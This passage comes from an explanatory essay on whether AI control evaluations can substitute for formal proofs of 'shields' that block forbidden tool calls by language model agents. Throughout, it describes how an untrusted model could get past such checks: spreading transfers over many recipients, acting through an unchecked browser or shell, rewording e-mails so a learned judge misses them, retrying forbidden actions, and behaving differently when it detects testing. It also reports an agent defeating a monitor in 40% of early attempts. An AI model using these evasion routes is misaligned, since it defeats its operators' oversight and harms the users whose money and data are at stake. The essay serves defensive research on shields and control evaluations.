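# Can AI control evaluations replace formal guarantees for shields?

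## Shields, monitors and control evaluations

A shield is software that checks each action an AI agent proposes before it takes effect, and blocks or replaces any action that would break a rule. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. For some shields, there is a proof that no forbidden action gets through under stated assumptions. Many others have no such proof, usually because the rule depends on what a piece of text means, so developers rely on tests instead. A control evaluation is a test for cases where the agent might be working against its safeguards. A team of attackers uses an AI model to try to get past the safeguards, and the testers count how often a forbidden action succeeds. Anyone deciding whether an agent may handle money or private records has to know how far to trust each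 kind of evidence, and whether a good test result can replace a missing proof.

### How an agent acts through tools

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, which are functions that send an e-mail, query a database, edit a file or move money. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how the model and the code around it divide the work. The developer declares which operations are available and what form their inputs take. To use a tool, the model only outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary code outside the model always reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result. This often repeats many times before the model gives a final answer.

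The shield sits between the request and the code that would carry it out. A payment at that point is still only a tool name and a few arguments, so refusing it loses some work at most. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers run the operation, and the developer's application usually receives the request only after the operation has finished, which is too late for a shield inside the application to block it.

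Engineers first proposed shields for hardware, before language model agents existed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or after, by correcting the choice only if it is unsafe. Shields for language model agents mostly act after the choice, since the model can write any request. Alshiekh and colleagues also asked for minimum interference, meaning that the shield should forbid an action only if it could endanger safety.

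A shield for a car has to plan ahead. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so a shield that checked only for the moment of falling would be useless. Its designers therefore need at least a rough model of how the car moves. An office assistant is easier to shield in this respect, because blocking one e-mail does not cause another to be sent, so blocking is nearly always safe.

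The shield enforces a specification, which states precisely which sequences of actions are forbidden. The specifications that suit a shield are safety properties, rules of the form "this never happens". Under the definition that Alshiekh and colleagues use, any sequence that breaks such a rule does so after a finite number of steps, and nothing that follows can undo the violation. "The water in the tank never falls below one litre" is a safety property, because a single reading below one litre is enough to show that the rule has been broken. "A confirmation eventually follows every payment" is not, because a missing confirmation might still arrive, however long it has been delayed.

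### Blocking and observing

A monitor observes an agent's actions and reports or scores them, while a shield can stop them. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) makes the same distinction between runtime verification, which detects violations, and runtime enforcement, which prevents them, and it classes shields as enforcement. The difference depends more on how the check is connected to the agent than on how sophisticated the check is. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, points out that software notified of an operation in advance is still a passive observer if nothing holds the operation back while the check runs. An alert that arrives after an action can lead someone to shut the agent down or undo part of the harm, but it cannot prevent the action.

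OpenAI has built both a monitor that checks agents' actions afterwards and a reviewer that can block them beforehand. According to IT Brief Australia, the monitor went through tens of millions of sessions of the company's internal coding agents in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal attacks. Faster checking could eventually allow it to act beforehand too. The reviewer, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex called Auto-review, checks requests to act outside the agent's sandbox, the isolated workspace in which it may act freely. It can refuse a request before anything runs.

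Writers in the field use these terms loosely. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, uses "pre-execution guardrails" for checks that decide whether a tool call should proceed. Other writers say "gate", and Ferrando uses "monitor" even for components whose verdict can block an action. The useful distinction between these components is whether the action has to wait for the verdict.

Ferrando also separates attempts from effects. A request that the shield refuses stays in the audit record but is not added to the sequence of events that actually happened. If a model attempts forty forbidden transfers and the shield stops them all, the shield has not failed, but its operator has learned something alarming about the model.

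### An assistant with two rules

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the example of an assistant that sends e-mail and pays bills for its user. The assistant may never transfer more than a fixed sum to any one recipient in a day, and it may never send personal data to an address not on an approved list.

A program can check the transfer cap by keeping a running daily total for each recipient. When the assistant proposes a transfer, the program adds the amount to the total and compares the result with the cap. If the cap is $500 and the landlord has already received $420 today, the program allows a transfer of up to $80. Apart from these figures, it needs only a trustworthy clock to determine the date.

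The personal-data rule has an easy half and a hard half. Whether an address is on the approved list is a matter of looking it up. Whether the body of an e-mail contains personal data is a question about meaning: a sentence can disclose someone's illness without a single name or number that a program could match. Here the shield needs a learned judge, a trained model that decides whether an action falls under a rule, and that sometimes errs. In Ray's formal version the judge gives each proposed action a score *s*, and the shield blocks the action when *s* reaches a threshold *θ*. Two error rates describe it:

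- miss rate = P(the shield allows the action | the action is forbidden)
- false-block rate = P(the shield blocks the action | the action is permitted)

Lowering *θ* makes misses rarer and false blocks more common. At the extreme, a shield that blocks every e-mail has a miss rate of zero, but nobody would want to use the assistant.

Both rates depend on which actions are tested. A judge that rarely misses a leak in ordinary office mail may do much worse on messages written to get past it, so a miss rate means little unless the reader knows who wrote the test cases.

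*LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a shield whose rules are written in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The rules can refer to the current state and to earlier events in the session, and the developers proved that the checking procedure agrees with the rules' formal meaning. On τ²-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents, agents without the shield executed at least 33 calls that violated the rules, while agents with it executed none.

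Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a learned classifier as a shield. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the classifier reviews each tool call and aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. No theorem guarantees that it judges these actions correctly, so the evidence for it is empirical. In one experiment it blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%, while paid human testers who saw the same commands as permission prompts stopped 143. On synthetic attacks by the evaluation company Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the rate on real traffic, since the attacks were far more malicious than the agent's normal conduct, and says that the system does not eliminate risk.

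### What makes a test a control evaluation

A control evaluation tests safeguards against an untrusted model, which is one that is capable of doing harm and that nobody has shown to be free of harmful intent. A blue team designs the safeguards, a red team directs the untrusted model against them, and the testers count the failures. *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes this as a game between the two teams that yields empirical evidence for a safety claim. In Google DeepMind's version, given in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the human red team controls every untrusted model in the scenario. For the office assistant, the red team would make it try to send personal data to an unapproved address, and each such e-mail that leaves the system would count as one failure.

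Security testers have long hired people to attack systems, but usually to play a human adversary. In *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, Soto explains that the red team plays the user when the worry is a malicious user, but turns the AI into the adversary when the worry is the AI itself. Anthropic has published results from a test against outsiders. It commissioned 720 attempts at prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material the agent will read, and none succeeded against three Claude models running with the shield. This is good evidence about outsiders trying to hijack a cooperative agent, but much weaker evidence about an agent that is itself working against the shield, with access to everything the user has given it.

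A control evaluation also does not establish whether the model would try to do harm. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes propensity, which is what a system would do, from capability, which is what it could do. Researchers test propensity by putting the model in a situation that could prompt harmful behaviour and observing what it does. Seeing no harmful behaviour proves little, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a survey of safety research priorities, reports that Apollo Research found so much awareness of being tested in Claude 4.6 that it could not offer its results as reliable evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend.

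*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) recommends both propensity tests and control evaluations. It calls control measures a "secondary parachute" in case a misaligned model passes the propensity tests. In a control evaluation, evaluators assume the worst about the model's intentions and test whether the safeguards would still hold. The result doesn't depend on judging those intentions correctly, but it is still uncertain because the red team may not attack as well as the model could.

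### Safety cases, and what "replace" means

Proofs and test results are evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Neither is enough by itself to authorise that use. Safety cases are common in other industries, and UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* takes its definition from a British defence standard, which ties the argument to a given application in a given environment. So an argument that the assistant is safe with a $500 cap in one office does not show that it is safe in a bank. UK AISI expects safety cases for AI to combine several kinds of evidence, including mathematical arguments and the failure of a well-motivated red team to break the safeguards. It adds that a red team's failure counts only alongside a positive argument that the team was good enough to have succeeded.

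Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four types, which they illustrate with a robber and a diamond.

In an inability argument, the robber could not steal the diamond in any realistic setting, just as an infant could not. In a control argument, the robber could steal it if free, but is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could steal it but would not, perhaps out of firm respect for the law. A deference argument relies on the word of a credible security service. For AI, that service is another AI system whose judgement has earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly this order as systems become more capable.

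An inability argument fails for the assistant because its operator has given it a working payment tool. A trustworthiness argument would require confidence in the model's propensities, which are hard to establish for the reasons above. A control argument is still possible, because the shield prevents the assistant from bringing about a forbidden transfer or e-mail. Clymer and colleagues say that control arguments should assume untrusted models pursue their best available strategy. They also set a demanding standard for the whole safety case, which must show that the probability of catastrophe over the deployment period is below a threshold such as 0.1%.

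The four types classify claims but don't specify what supports them. For the transfer cap, a proof about a short program can support the claim that the shield holds. For the personal-data rule, that claim has to rest at least partly on the results of a red team's attacks on a learned judge. Proofs and control evaluations can therefore serve the same role in the argument, so it makes sense to ask whether one can replace the other.

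A control evaluation replaces a proof only if the evaluation alone justifies the deployment decision that the proof would otherwise have had to justify. The operator would then give the assistant the same mailbox, payment tool and freedom to act without human approval that a proof covering both rules would have justified, and the red team's count of failures would be the only evidence that the shield works. *LEANGUARD* proves its checker correct before benchmarking it, so its tests supplement the proof rather than replace it.

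## What a proof of shield correctness establishes

A proof that a shield is correct covers every sequence of actions the agent could propose, including those no red team has thought of. But the proof depends on assumptions about the world around the shield that it cannot itself establish. The way Alshiekh and colleagues construct a shield illustrates both points.

### Building a shield for a water tank

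Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and not at all while it is closed. It flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

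The designers first turn these rules into a safety automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows. The automaton reads the tank's history one second at a time, and its current state records the past information needed to check the rules, such as how long ago the valve last moved. Any breach of a rule leads to an error state, so the rules have to be safety properties.

A second automaton, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction, describes how the water level can respond to the valve. It can be crude. For instance, it can ignore the heater, since no rule concerns energy. But it must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real tank can do. It may also allow things the real tank never does.

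The designers then combine the two automata into a game with 602 states. On each turn, an opponent representing the environment picks the next observation, and the system responds with a valve setting. The opponent wins if play ever reaches the error state. A strategy that succeeds against a hostile opponent will also succeed in an environment that isn't trying to cause errors. If the opponent makes a move that the abstraction rules out, the system wins automatically, because its designers only promised to handle tanks that fit the abstraction.

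In some states, an error can no longer be prevented even though none has happened yet, as when a car is too close to a cliff to brake in time. An algorithm finds these states by working backwards. It removes the error state, then every state from which the opponent can force play into a removed state on the next turn, and repeats the second step until no more states qualify. The remaining states form the winning region *W*, from which the system can stay safe forever.

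The shield follows directly. If *g* is the current state of the game, *l* the latest observation and *δ* the function that gives the next state, then

- allowed actions = all *a* such that *δ*(*g*, *l*, *a*) is in *W*

For the tank, this rule produces two thresholds that anyone can check by hand. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out, so the level rises by 6 litres. The shield therefore lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, since the level can reach only 99. It blocks opening at 94 because the level could reach 100, even though some water would probably flow out in the meantime. After the valve closes, the level can fall by 3 litres before the valve may open again, so the shield lets the agent close it at 4 litres but not at 3. With 1 litre left, the agent can still keep the tank from emptying by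 opening the valve, which brings in at least as much water as can flow out.

### The theorem and its quantifier

What Alshiekh and colleagues prove about such a shield can be put in one line, where *g*ₜ is the state of the game at time *t*:

- for every agent, every environment that the abstraction covers, and every time *t*: *g*ₜ is in *W*

The proof is by induction. Play starts inside *W*. From any state in *W*, whatever the next observation is, at least one action leads to a state in *W*, and the shield allows only such actions. Play therefore never leaves *W*, so it never reaches the error state, which lies outside *W*.

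The theorem holds for every agent because its proof uses no fact about the agent's training, skill or aims. It applies equally to an agent that picks valve settings at random and to one that is trying to flood the building.

The guarantee depends just as much on the environment behaving as the abstraction describes. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the system can reach the specification's error state only after it has departed from the abstraction. If a pipe cracks and drains 2 litres a second, and the agent closes the valve when the tank holds 4 litres, the tank is dry two seconds later even though the shield has done exactly what the theorem promised.

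They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. Whenever it forbids an action, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. Unnecessary blocks therefore come from a loose abstraction. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the same effect in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, for a train that may accelerate only if it could still stop before a fixed point. If the designers know only a pessimistic bound on how well the train responds to its controls, the shield will make it brake far too early. They tighten the bound with measurements taken while the train runs, but the guarantee then holds with high probability instead of certainty.

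A smaller version of the same proof works for the transfer cap in the office example. Let *T* be the sum already sent to a recipient today and *C* the cap, and let the shield allow a transfer of *x* only if *T* + *x* ≤ *C*. *T* starts the day at zero, each allowed transfer keeps it at or below *C*, and a refused transfer leaves it unchanged, so *T* never exceeds *C*. The designers don't need to solve a game here, because refusing a transfer is always safe.

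### When the abstraction comes from data

A conservative abstraction is easy to write down for a tank with known flow rates. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) say that designers seldom have such knowledge in practice, so the paper's method estimates the environment from samples. For each action in each state, it counts how often each outcome follows and computes a confidence interval for that outcome's true probability. The shield then plans against the worst probabilities that fit all the intervals.

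This changes the theorem to a guarantee that, with a stated confidence, the agent obeys the rule with at least a stated probability. In experiments on three simulated tasks, with a confidence level of 95%, these shields met the required probability. Shields built on single best estimates, with no allowance for error, often fell short when samples were few. But in one version of the game Pacman, small samples left so much uncertainty that the designers could not build a shield with the cautious method.

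Sampling also cannot show that an outcome is impossible. After ten thousand trials without a burst pipe, a pipe could still burst on the next one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that they know which outcomes are possible or that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start with no prior knowledge of the system and let the shield learn a model as the agent explores. They claim only that this makes undesired events much rarer during training. So even when a shield's proof is valid, its safety can depend partly on statistical evidence.

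### A theorem for language model agents

Nobody can write a conservative abstraction of everything that might follow from sending an e-mail. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) avoid needing one by limiting the rules to what leaves the agent's own software. They verify the agent framework, which is the ordinary code around the model.

The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It represents the language model as a procedure with no body and specifies only that the procedure returns one of a fixed list of actions, together with its arguments. Dafny must therefore check the surrounding code against every value the procedure could return. Verification researchers call this a havoc oracle. It stands for any model, including one that has read the framework's code and is searching for a way to bypass its checks.

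The rest of the proof connects two descriptions of the framework. The abstract one is simple enough for a direct proof that it obeys the policy. The concrete one follows the framework's actual loop. In both, each step takes an action from the oracle and produces a boundary event, which is whatever crosses to the outside, such as a file read or a tool call. A refused action produces an event with no effect. The concrete description *refines* the abstract one if three conditions hold:

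- The two start in matching states.
- Whenever the concrete system takes a step on some action, the abstract one can take a step on the same action, with a matching event and a matching new state.
- If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the concrete step it matches.

The soundness theorem has two premises: every run of the abstract system obeys the policy, whatever actions come in, and the concrete system refines the abstract one. It follows that every run of the concrete system obeys the policy at every step, whatever produced the actions. To prove this, Moon and Varshney take an arbitrary concrete run and feed the same actions to the abstract system. The second condition lets them match the two runs step by step. The abstract run obeys the policy by the first premise, and the third condition carries that result back to the concrete run.

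They applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework in which a workflow is a graph and a loop moves from node to node. The verified interface has four kinds of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside a configured workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. If a model outputs a request for a file outside the workspace, the loop produces the event with no effect and reads nothing.

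Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. Across four runs on two workflows, Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the workflow. These workflows are small, and Moon and Varshney say the engineering test will be whether the method works on frameworks with dozens of kinds of action and more complicated logic.

### What the proof takes for granted

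The theorem is about modelled events, but its users care about real files and real money. To extend the guarantee to real effects, Moon and Varshney need to assume effect exclusivity, which means that the agent can affect the world only through the interface the shield checks. If every real effect corresponds to a modelled event, then every real effect obeys the policy.

Suppose the office assistant's payment tool has a verified cap of $500, but the assistant also has a web browser in which its user is logged in to the bank. The assistant can still empty the account through the browser, even though the proof of the cap remains valid. Moon and Varshney list direct calls to Python, open access to files or the network, and flaws in the operating system or hardware among the routes their theorem does not cover. They recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox to limit the damage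 if one of these routes is open.

Other proofs about agents rest on similar assumptions. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) contains a proof, also by induction over the agent's actions, that assumes "complete physical mediation" and no side effects outside the model. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the language model as an adversary that may do anything, and its proof covers only the scripts and the code that dispatches them. In each case the designers have to show by other means that nothing can bypass the checked path.

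The second assumption is that the specification captures the rule people had in mind. If the office assistant sends $500 to each of a hundred recipients in a day, it has spent $50,000 without breaking the transfer cap. The shield would be provably correct and the user would still be furious. No checker can find this mistake, because the intention it departs from was never written down. (The assistant's rule on personal data is hard even to write down precisely.)

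The third assumption is that the tools work correctly. Moon and Varshney's theorem is about a state machine described in Dafny, but the deployed program is Python code that Dafny's compiler produces. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, point out that neither Dafny's compiler nor its verifier has a correctness proof, and that both have had bugs that undermine their guarantees. They built verified replacements for part of the language. The runtime must also turn the model's raw text into a typed action, and the proof assumes that the code for this is correct.

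Moon and Varshney tested the compiled program with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones. This is good evidence that the compiler worked correctly, but it isn't a proof. The universal claim applies to the state machine, and it extends to the running program only as far as one trusts the steps between them.

### Specifications that are vacuously true

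A specification can also be true for the wrong reason. "Every transfer in the log is within the cap" is a useful guarantee if the shield logs every transfer. If the shield never writes to the log, the statement is vacuously true, because an empty log contains no transfer above the cap.

Moon and Varshney ran into this in their second workflow, an agent that looks up documents before it answers. The agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, but the template for safety properties had no field for documents, only for file paths, tool calls and steps. The outcome depended on whether the language model that wrote the safety property could see the framework's code.

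When it could not see the code, it used the tool-call field to represent documents, and the proof established that the agent reads only approved documents. When it could see the code, it recognised that documents were not tool calls and left the field empty. Dafny then proved that every recorded tool call was on the approved list, which was true because there were no recorded tool calls. The proof placed no limit on which documents the agent could read.

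Both versions passed all the checks that Moon and Varshney had set up to catch bad specifications. One check required the specification to be well formed. Another removed the substance of the proof and required verification to fail, since a specification that still passes imposes no requirements. In a third, a language model planted a plausible error in the proof, and again verification had to fail. These checks examined a different part of the proof from the one that contained the empty clause. Moon and Varshney conclude that they also need to check that each safety clause applies to something that can happen.

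Hardware engineers have known for decades that a formula can pass verification trivially. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes an IBM report that typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid when engineers first ran a verification, and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The problem has become more pressing now that software writes specifications automatically. In *Spec-Harness* (2026), 25.7% of the specifications that a verifier accepted were vacuous. In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs from one pipeline, but only 1.9% tied the proof to a property defined in the specification. For many of the others, the proof established little more than that the program was well formed and would terminate.

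These figures come from collections of general programs, so they don't estimate how often the proof of a shield is empty. A person can read a rule as short as the transfer cap and see what it means. But the figures show that a checker's approval is weak evidence about the specification, particularly when a language model wrote it. Showing the model the code can make the specification worse. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that, when the code was faulty, specifications were more often wrong because the code had misled the model than merely too weak. This supports Moon and Varshney's decision to have the safety property written without access to the code.

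### What a more capable model changes

The theorem covers every action of the fixed type, regardless of how the model chooses among them. A more capable model may choose more cleverly, but it has no additional actions to choose from, so the proof needs no revision when the operator installs a new model behind the same interface. This is an advantage over testing, because a red team's failure to break a safeguard with this year's model may be weak evidence that the safeguard will withstand next year's.

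Moon and Varshney go further and argue that greater model capability does not threaten the assumptions either, because the match between specification and running code is a property of ordinary software. They are right that a more capable model does not make a true assumption false, but it can find an assumption that was false all along.

They mention a flaw in the Linux kernel, disclosed in April 2026, that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade and let a program gain privileges it should not have had. On an affected machine, effect exclusivity could have been false throughout those years. That would have mattered a great deal, but only with an agent that could find the flaw. Similarly, a clumsy assistant is unlikely to exploit the gap in the transfer cap by spreading forbidden spending over a hundred recipients, but a capable one that wanted to move money would soon think of it.

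An operator who upgrades the model can keep the proof but should recheck its assumptions. Testing that was thorough enough to confirm the old model couldn't bypass the interface may not be enough for the new one.

### Why a general shell empties the guarantee

Capability matters most when the interface is broad. Many coding agents have a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent types. A typed interface treats this as a single kind of action, "run this command", whose argument can be an arbitrary program. The soundness theorem still applies, but it shows only that the framework runs no command the policy forbids, which restricts nothing if the policy allows every command. Moon and Varshney say that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that everything then depends on what the shell lets a command do.

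A stricter policy could inspect the text of each command, but the same text can have different effects. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) give an example in which an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but may not upload the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into it, and then uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but the policy permits only the first. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that provable enforcement usually needs a well-defined vocabulary of actions, while agents combine tools as they go and their range of actions is open-ended.

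One answer is to replace the shell with a few narrow tools. This gives the strongest guarantee but takes away much of what makes a coding agent useful.

Sistla and colleagues keep the shell and move the check to a lower level. Their system, Tether, runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. As the command runs, Tether records its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file or contact another machine. It uses these calls to infer a sequence of simple actions, drawn from a list of eleven that includes read, copy and upload, and checks the sequence against a policy. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

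The policy also keeps a label for each file. In the inventory example, copying the inventory marks the report as sensitive, so Tether blocks the second upload. System calls do not show exactly which data went where, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether conservatively treats the second file as containing data from the first.

This restores a fixed vocabulary, which makes a proof possible again. The policy that Sistla and colleagues use has 24 rules and many exceptions, too many for a reader to be confident that it has no gaps. They therefore state seven short properties the policy should have, such as that data labelled secret never reaches the agent, and prove in Lean that it has them for action sequences of any length. Someone who wants to judge whether the policy is the right one can read those seven statements first. On two collections of recorded coding sessions,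 Tether blocked all 344 attacks it could model and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions.

The drawback is that more components have to be trusted, including the operating system's kernel, the software that records system calls, the network proxy and the step that infers actions from the recordings. The work does not cover attacks on the kernel or escapes from the sandbox. The inference step has no proof either, and any action it misses is never checked against the policy. Sistla and colleagues tested that step with randomly generated workflows and with an AI agent instructed to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version and in none after two more rounds of repairs.

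## What remains of the proof when the shield depends on a learned judge

The proofs described so far cover rules that a program can check exactly, such as a cap on transfers or a list of permitted files. The office assistant's other rule, that no personal data may go to an unapproved address, depends on a learned judge. We can still prove theorems about such a shield, but they take the judge's error rate as an input, and somebody has to measure that rate. For this rule, an operator who compares a certified shield with a red-teamed one is therefore comparing two kinds of estimate.

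### Exact enforcement with a perfect judge

Ray first assumes a judge that never errs. The shield may ask it a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each proposed action, such as whether an e-mail contains personal data. Ray then asks which rules a shield could enforce perfectly, meaning that no forbidden sequence of actions takes effect and the shield never interferes with an agent that is obeying the rule.

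The shield can enforce a safety property if its program can tell, from its memory and the judge's answers, whether the actions so far are permitted. It does this the same way it enforces the transfer cap, by refusing any action that would break the rule. It cannot enforce other kinds of rules. For example, if a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, the shield has to let the first payment through, and it cannot take the payment back if no confirmation comes.

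With a perfect judge, then, the personal-data rule would be as enforceable as the transfer cap. With a real one, the proof supports a weaker statement:

- no e-mail that the judge scores at or above *θ* goes to an address outside the approved list

This guarantee holds for every agent and is useful because it rules out mistakes in the address lookup and in the code that acts on the judge's verdict. But an e-mail that scores below *θ* may still contain personal data, and the proof puts no limit on how often that happens.

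### The frontier between misses and false blocks

Once the judge can err, the operator has to accept some misses, some false blocks, or both. Ray finds the best available tradeoff using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. The frontier consists of each miss rate paired with the lowest false-block rate that any decision rule can reach using the information the judge has before the action takes effect. The best rule divides the probability of that information if the action were forbidden by its probability if the action were permitted, and blocks the action when the ratio is high enough.

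To check the theory, Ray invents a judge whose scores follow a bell curve for permitted actions and a second bell curve, centred 2.5 standard deviations higher, for forbidden ones. The frontier for these two curves runs as follows:

| Miss rate | Lowest possible false-block rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 72% |

Both curves cover every possible score, so the miss rate reaches zero only if the shield blocks everything. Combining several judges or adding a wrapper doesn't help if they all use the same information. New information can help. For example, a judge that sees the whole conversation might separate the two groups better than one that sees only the e-mail.

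The trade-off between missing violations and blocking permitted calls also depends on the kind of violation. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on 60 labelled tool calls. It missed 15% of the violations and blocked 9% of the permitted calls. On tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to hijack tool-using agents, it blocked about the same share of permitted items but missed 46% of the violations. An operator therefore can't assume that a judge's documented error rates apply to personal data in office mail.

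### Many attempts

An untrusted model may try more than once. If the shield misses each forbidden action with probability *b*, independently of the others, it stops all *H* attempts with probability (1 − *b*)^*H*, and so

- P(at least one miss in *H* forbidden attempts) = 1 − (1 − *b*)^*H*

With a miss rate of 1% and 100 attempts, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To lower that chance to 5%, the operator would need a miss rate of about 0.05%, which Ray's invented judge could reach only by blocking about 78% of permitted actions.

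By the same formula, a miss is much less likely when the agent rarely proposes anything forbidden. If each action has an independent 1% chance of breaking the rule, the chance that the judge misses a violation in 100 actions is only about 1%. The same judge can therefore look excellent in ordinary use and still be close to useless against a model that keeps proposing forbidden actions.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the model sends the same e-mail a hundred times and the judge always gives it the same score, the hundred attempts amount to one, and the risk stays at 1%. At the other extreme, the attempts could differ in such a way that the judge is certain to miss exactly one of them. Without any assumption about how the misses are related, the most one can say is that the risk is at most *H* × *b*, which here is 100%. (The model may also change its behaviour after a block, which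 makes matters harder still.)

### A certificate from example violations

The frontier describes what the best threshold could achieve if the operator knew the distribution of scores, but in practice the operator has only a sample. Ray sets the threshold with a method from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), whose guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

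The operator collects *n* examples of forbidden actions and has the judge score them. Let *k*(*θ*) be the number that score below *θ*, which the shield would miss. For a target miss rate *a*, the operator picks the highest *θ* for which

- (*k*(*θ*) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *a*

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen forbidden action as a miss. With 199 examples and a target of 5%, the threshold can let through at most nine, because (9 + 1)/200 is exactly 5%.

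The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the examples and the next forbidden action were equally likely to arrive in any order. If the operator could score all 200 actions together, they could set the threshold as high as possible while missing no more than ten. The new action is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the chance of missing it would be at most 5%. The real threshold is set as if the new action were a miss, so it is never higher than this hypothetical one, and its chance of missing the new action is also at most 5%.

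This 5% is an average over both the new action and the examples that happened to be in the sample, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. An operator who drew unusually easy examples may have a shield that misses far more than 5%, and won't know it. A guarantee about one particular shield needs a confidence bound and more data.

For a whole episode of *H* attempts, Ray divides the permitted risk *δ* equally among the attempts and calibrates the judge to a miss rate of *δ*/*H*. The left side of the inequality is always at least 1/(*n* + 1), so holding the risk to 5% over 100 attempts requires at least 1,999 example violations. Ray also proves a version that treats each recorded episode as a single example and needs no division by *H*. Nineteen episodes would then be enough for a 5% target, but whole recorded episodes would have to be exchangeable with future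 ones.

If no threshold satisfies the inequality, the method blocks everything. This happened to all 23 judges that Ray tested on AgentDojo with a 5% target. There were only 35 violations, and each trial used half of them for calibration. Even with 18 examples and no misses, the left side of the inequality is 1/19, or 5.3%, which is above the target. A perfect judge would also have failed, so the result shows only that the sample was too small.

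At a target miss rate of 10%, the method could set a threshold, but only one that missed none of the calibration examples. With that threshold, Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, missed about 1% of the remaining violations and blocked 78% of the permitted tasks. The shield therefore meets its certificate but blocks too many permitted tasks to be useful in an office.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, found the same lower limit when they applied the method to individual fields of a tool call. Fields that specify an action's target, such as a recipient or an account, were common enough to support a 1% limit on violations. Fields holding credentials such as passwords were so rare that the lowest limit the data could support averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model.

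Pooling all the fields and certifying the average, the obvious remedy, can hide the failures that matter most. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks on agents, a shield calibrated to an average limit of 10% kept violations to 2.9% overall but allowed every attacked field that determined where an action went. For the office assistant, many harmless subject lines and greetings could keep the average low even if the judge never catches a wrong recipient.

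### When the model chooses what the judge sees

Exchangeability is plausible when violations are accidental. A careless assistant will leak personal data in much the same ways next month as last month. But an untrusted model can look for e-mail wording that the judge scores low. Its violations then no longer resemble the calibration examples, so the certificate doesn't apply to them.

Rahman and colleagues bound how far the risk can exceed its target when the calibration examples and the real violations come from different distributions. The excess is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. The bound is correct but hard to use, because nobody knows that distance in advance. Recalibrating on labelled examples of the new attacks restores the guarantee. In one of their experiments, the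 attacks changed form, and a threshold set on the old attacks let through 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case, against a limit of 2%. Recalibration brought violations back under the limit, but the shield then interfered with 84% of harmless fields.

Ray measures the adversary's power by a robustness margin *η*. The adversary may alter the text that the judge sees, up to some fixed amount, while the action itself stays the same. The margin is the largest increase in the miss rate that such changes can cause at any threshold. Each attempt then succeeds with probability at most *δ*/*H* + *η*, and adding up *H* attempts gives

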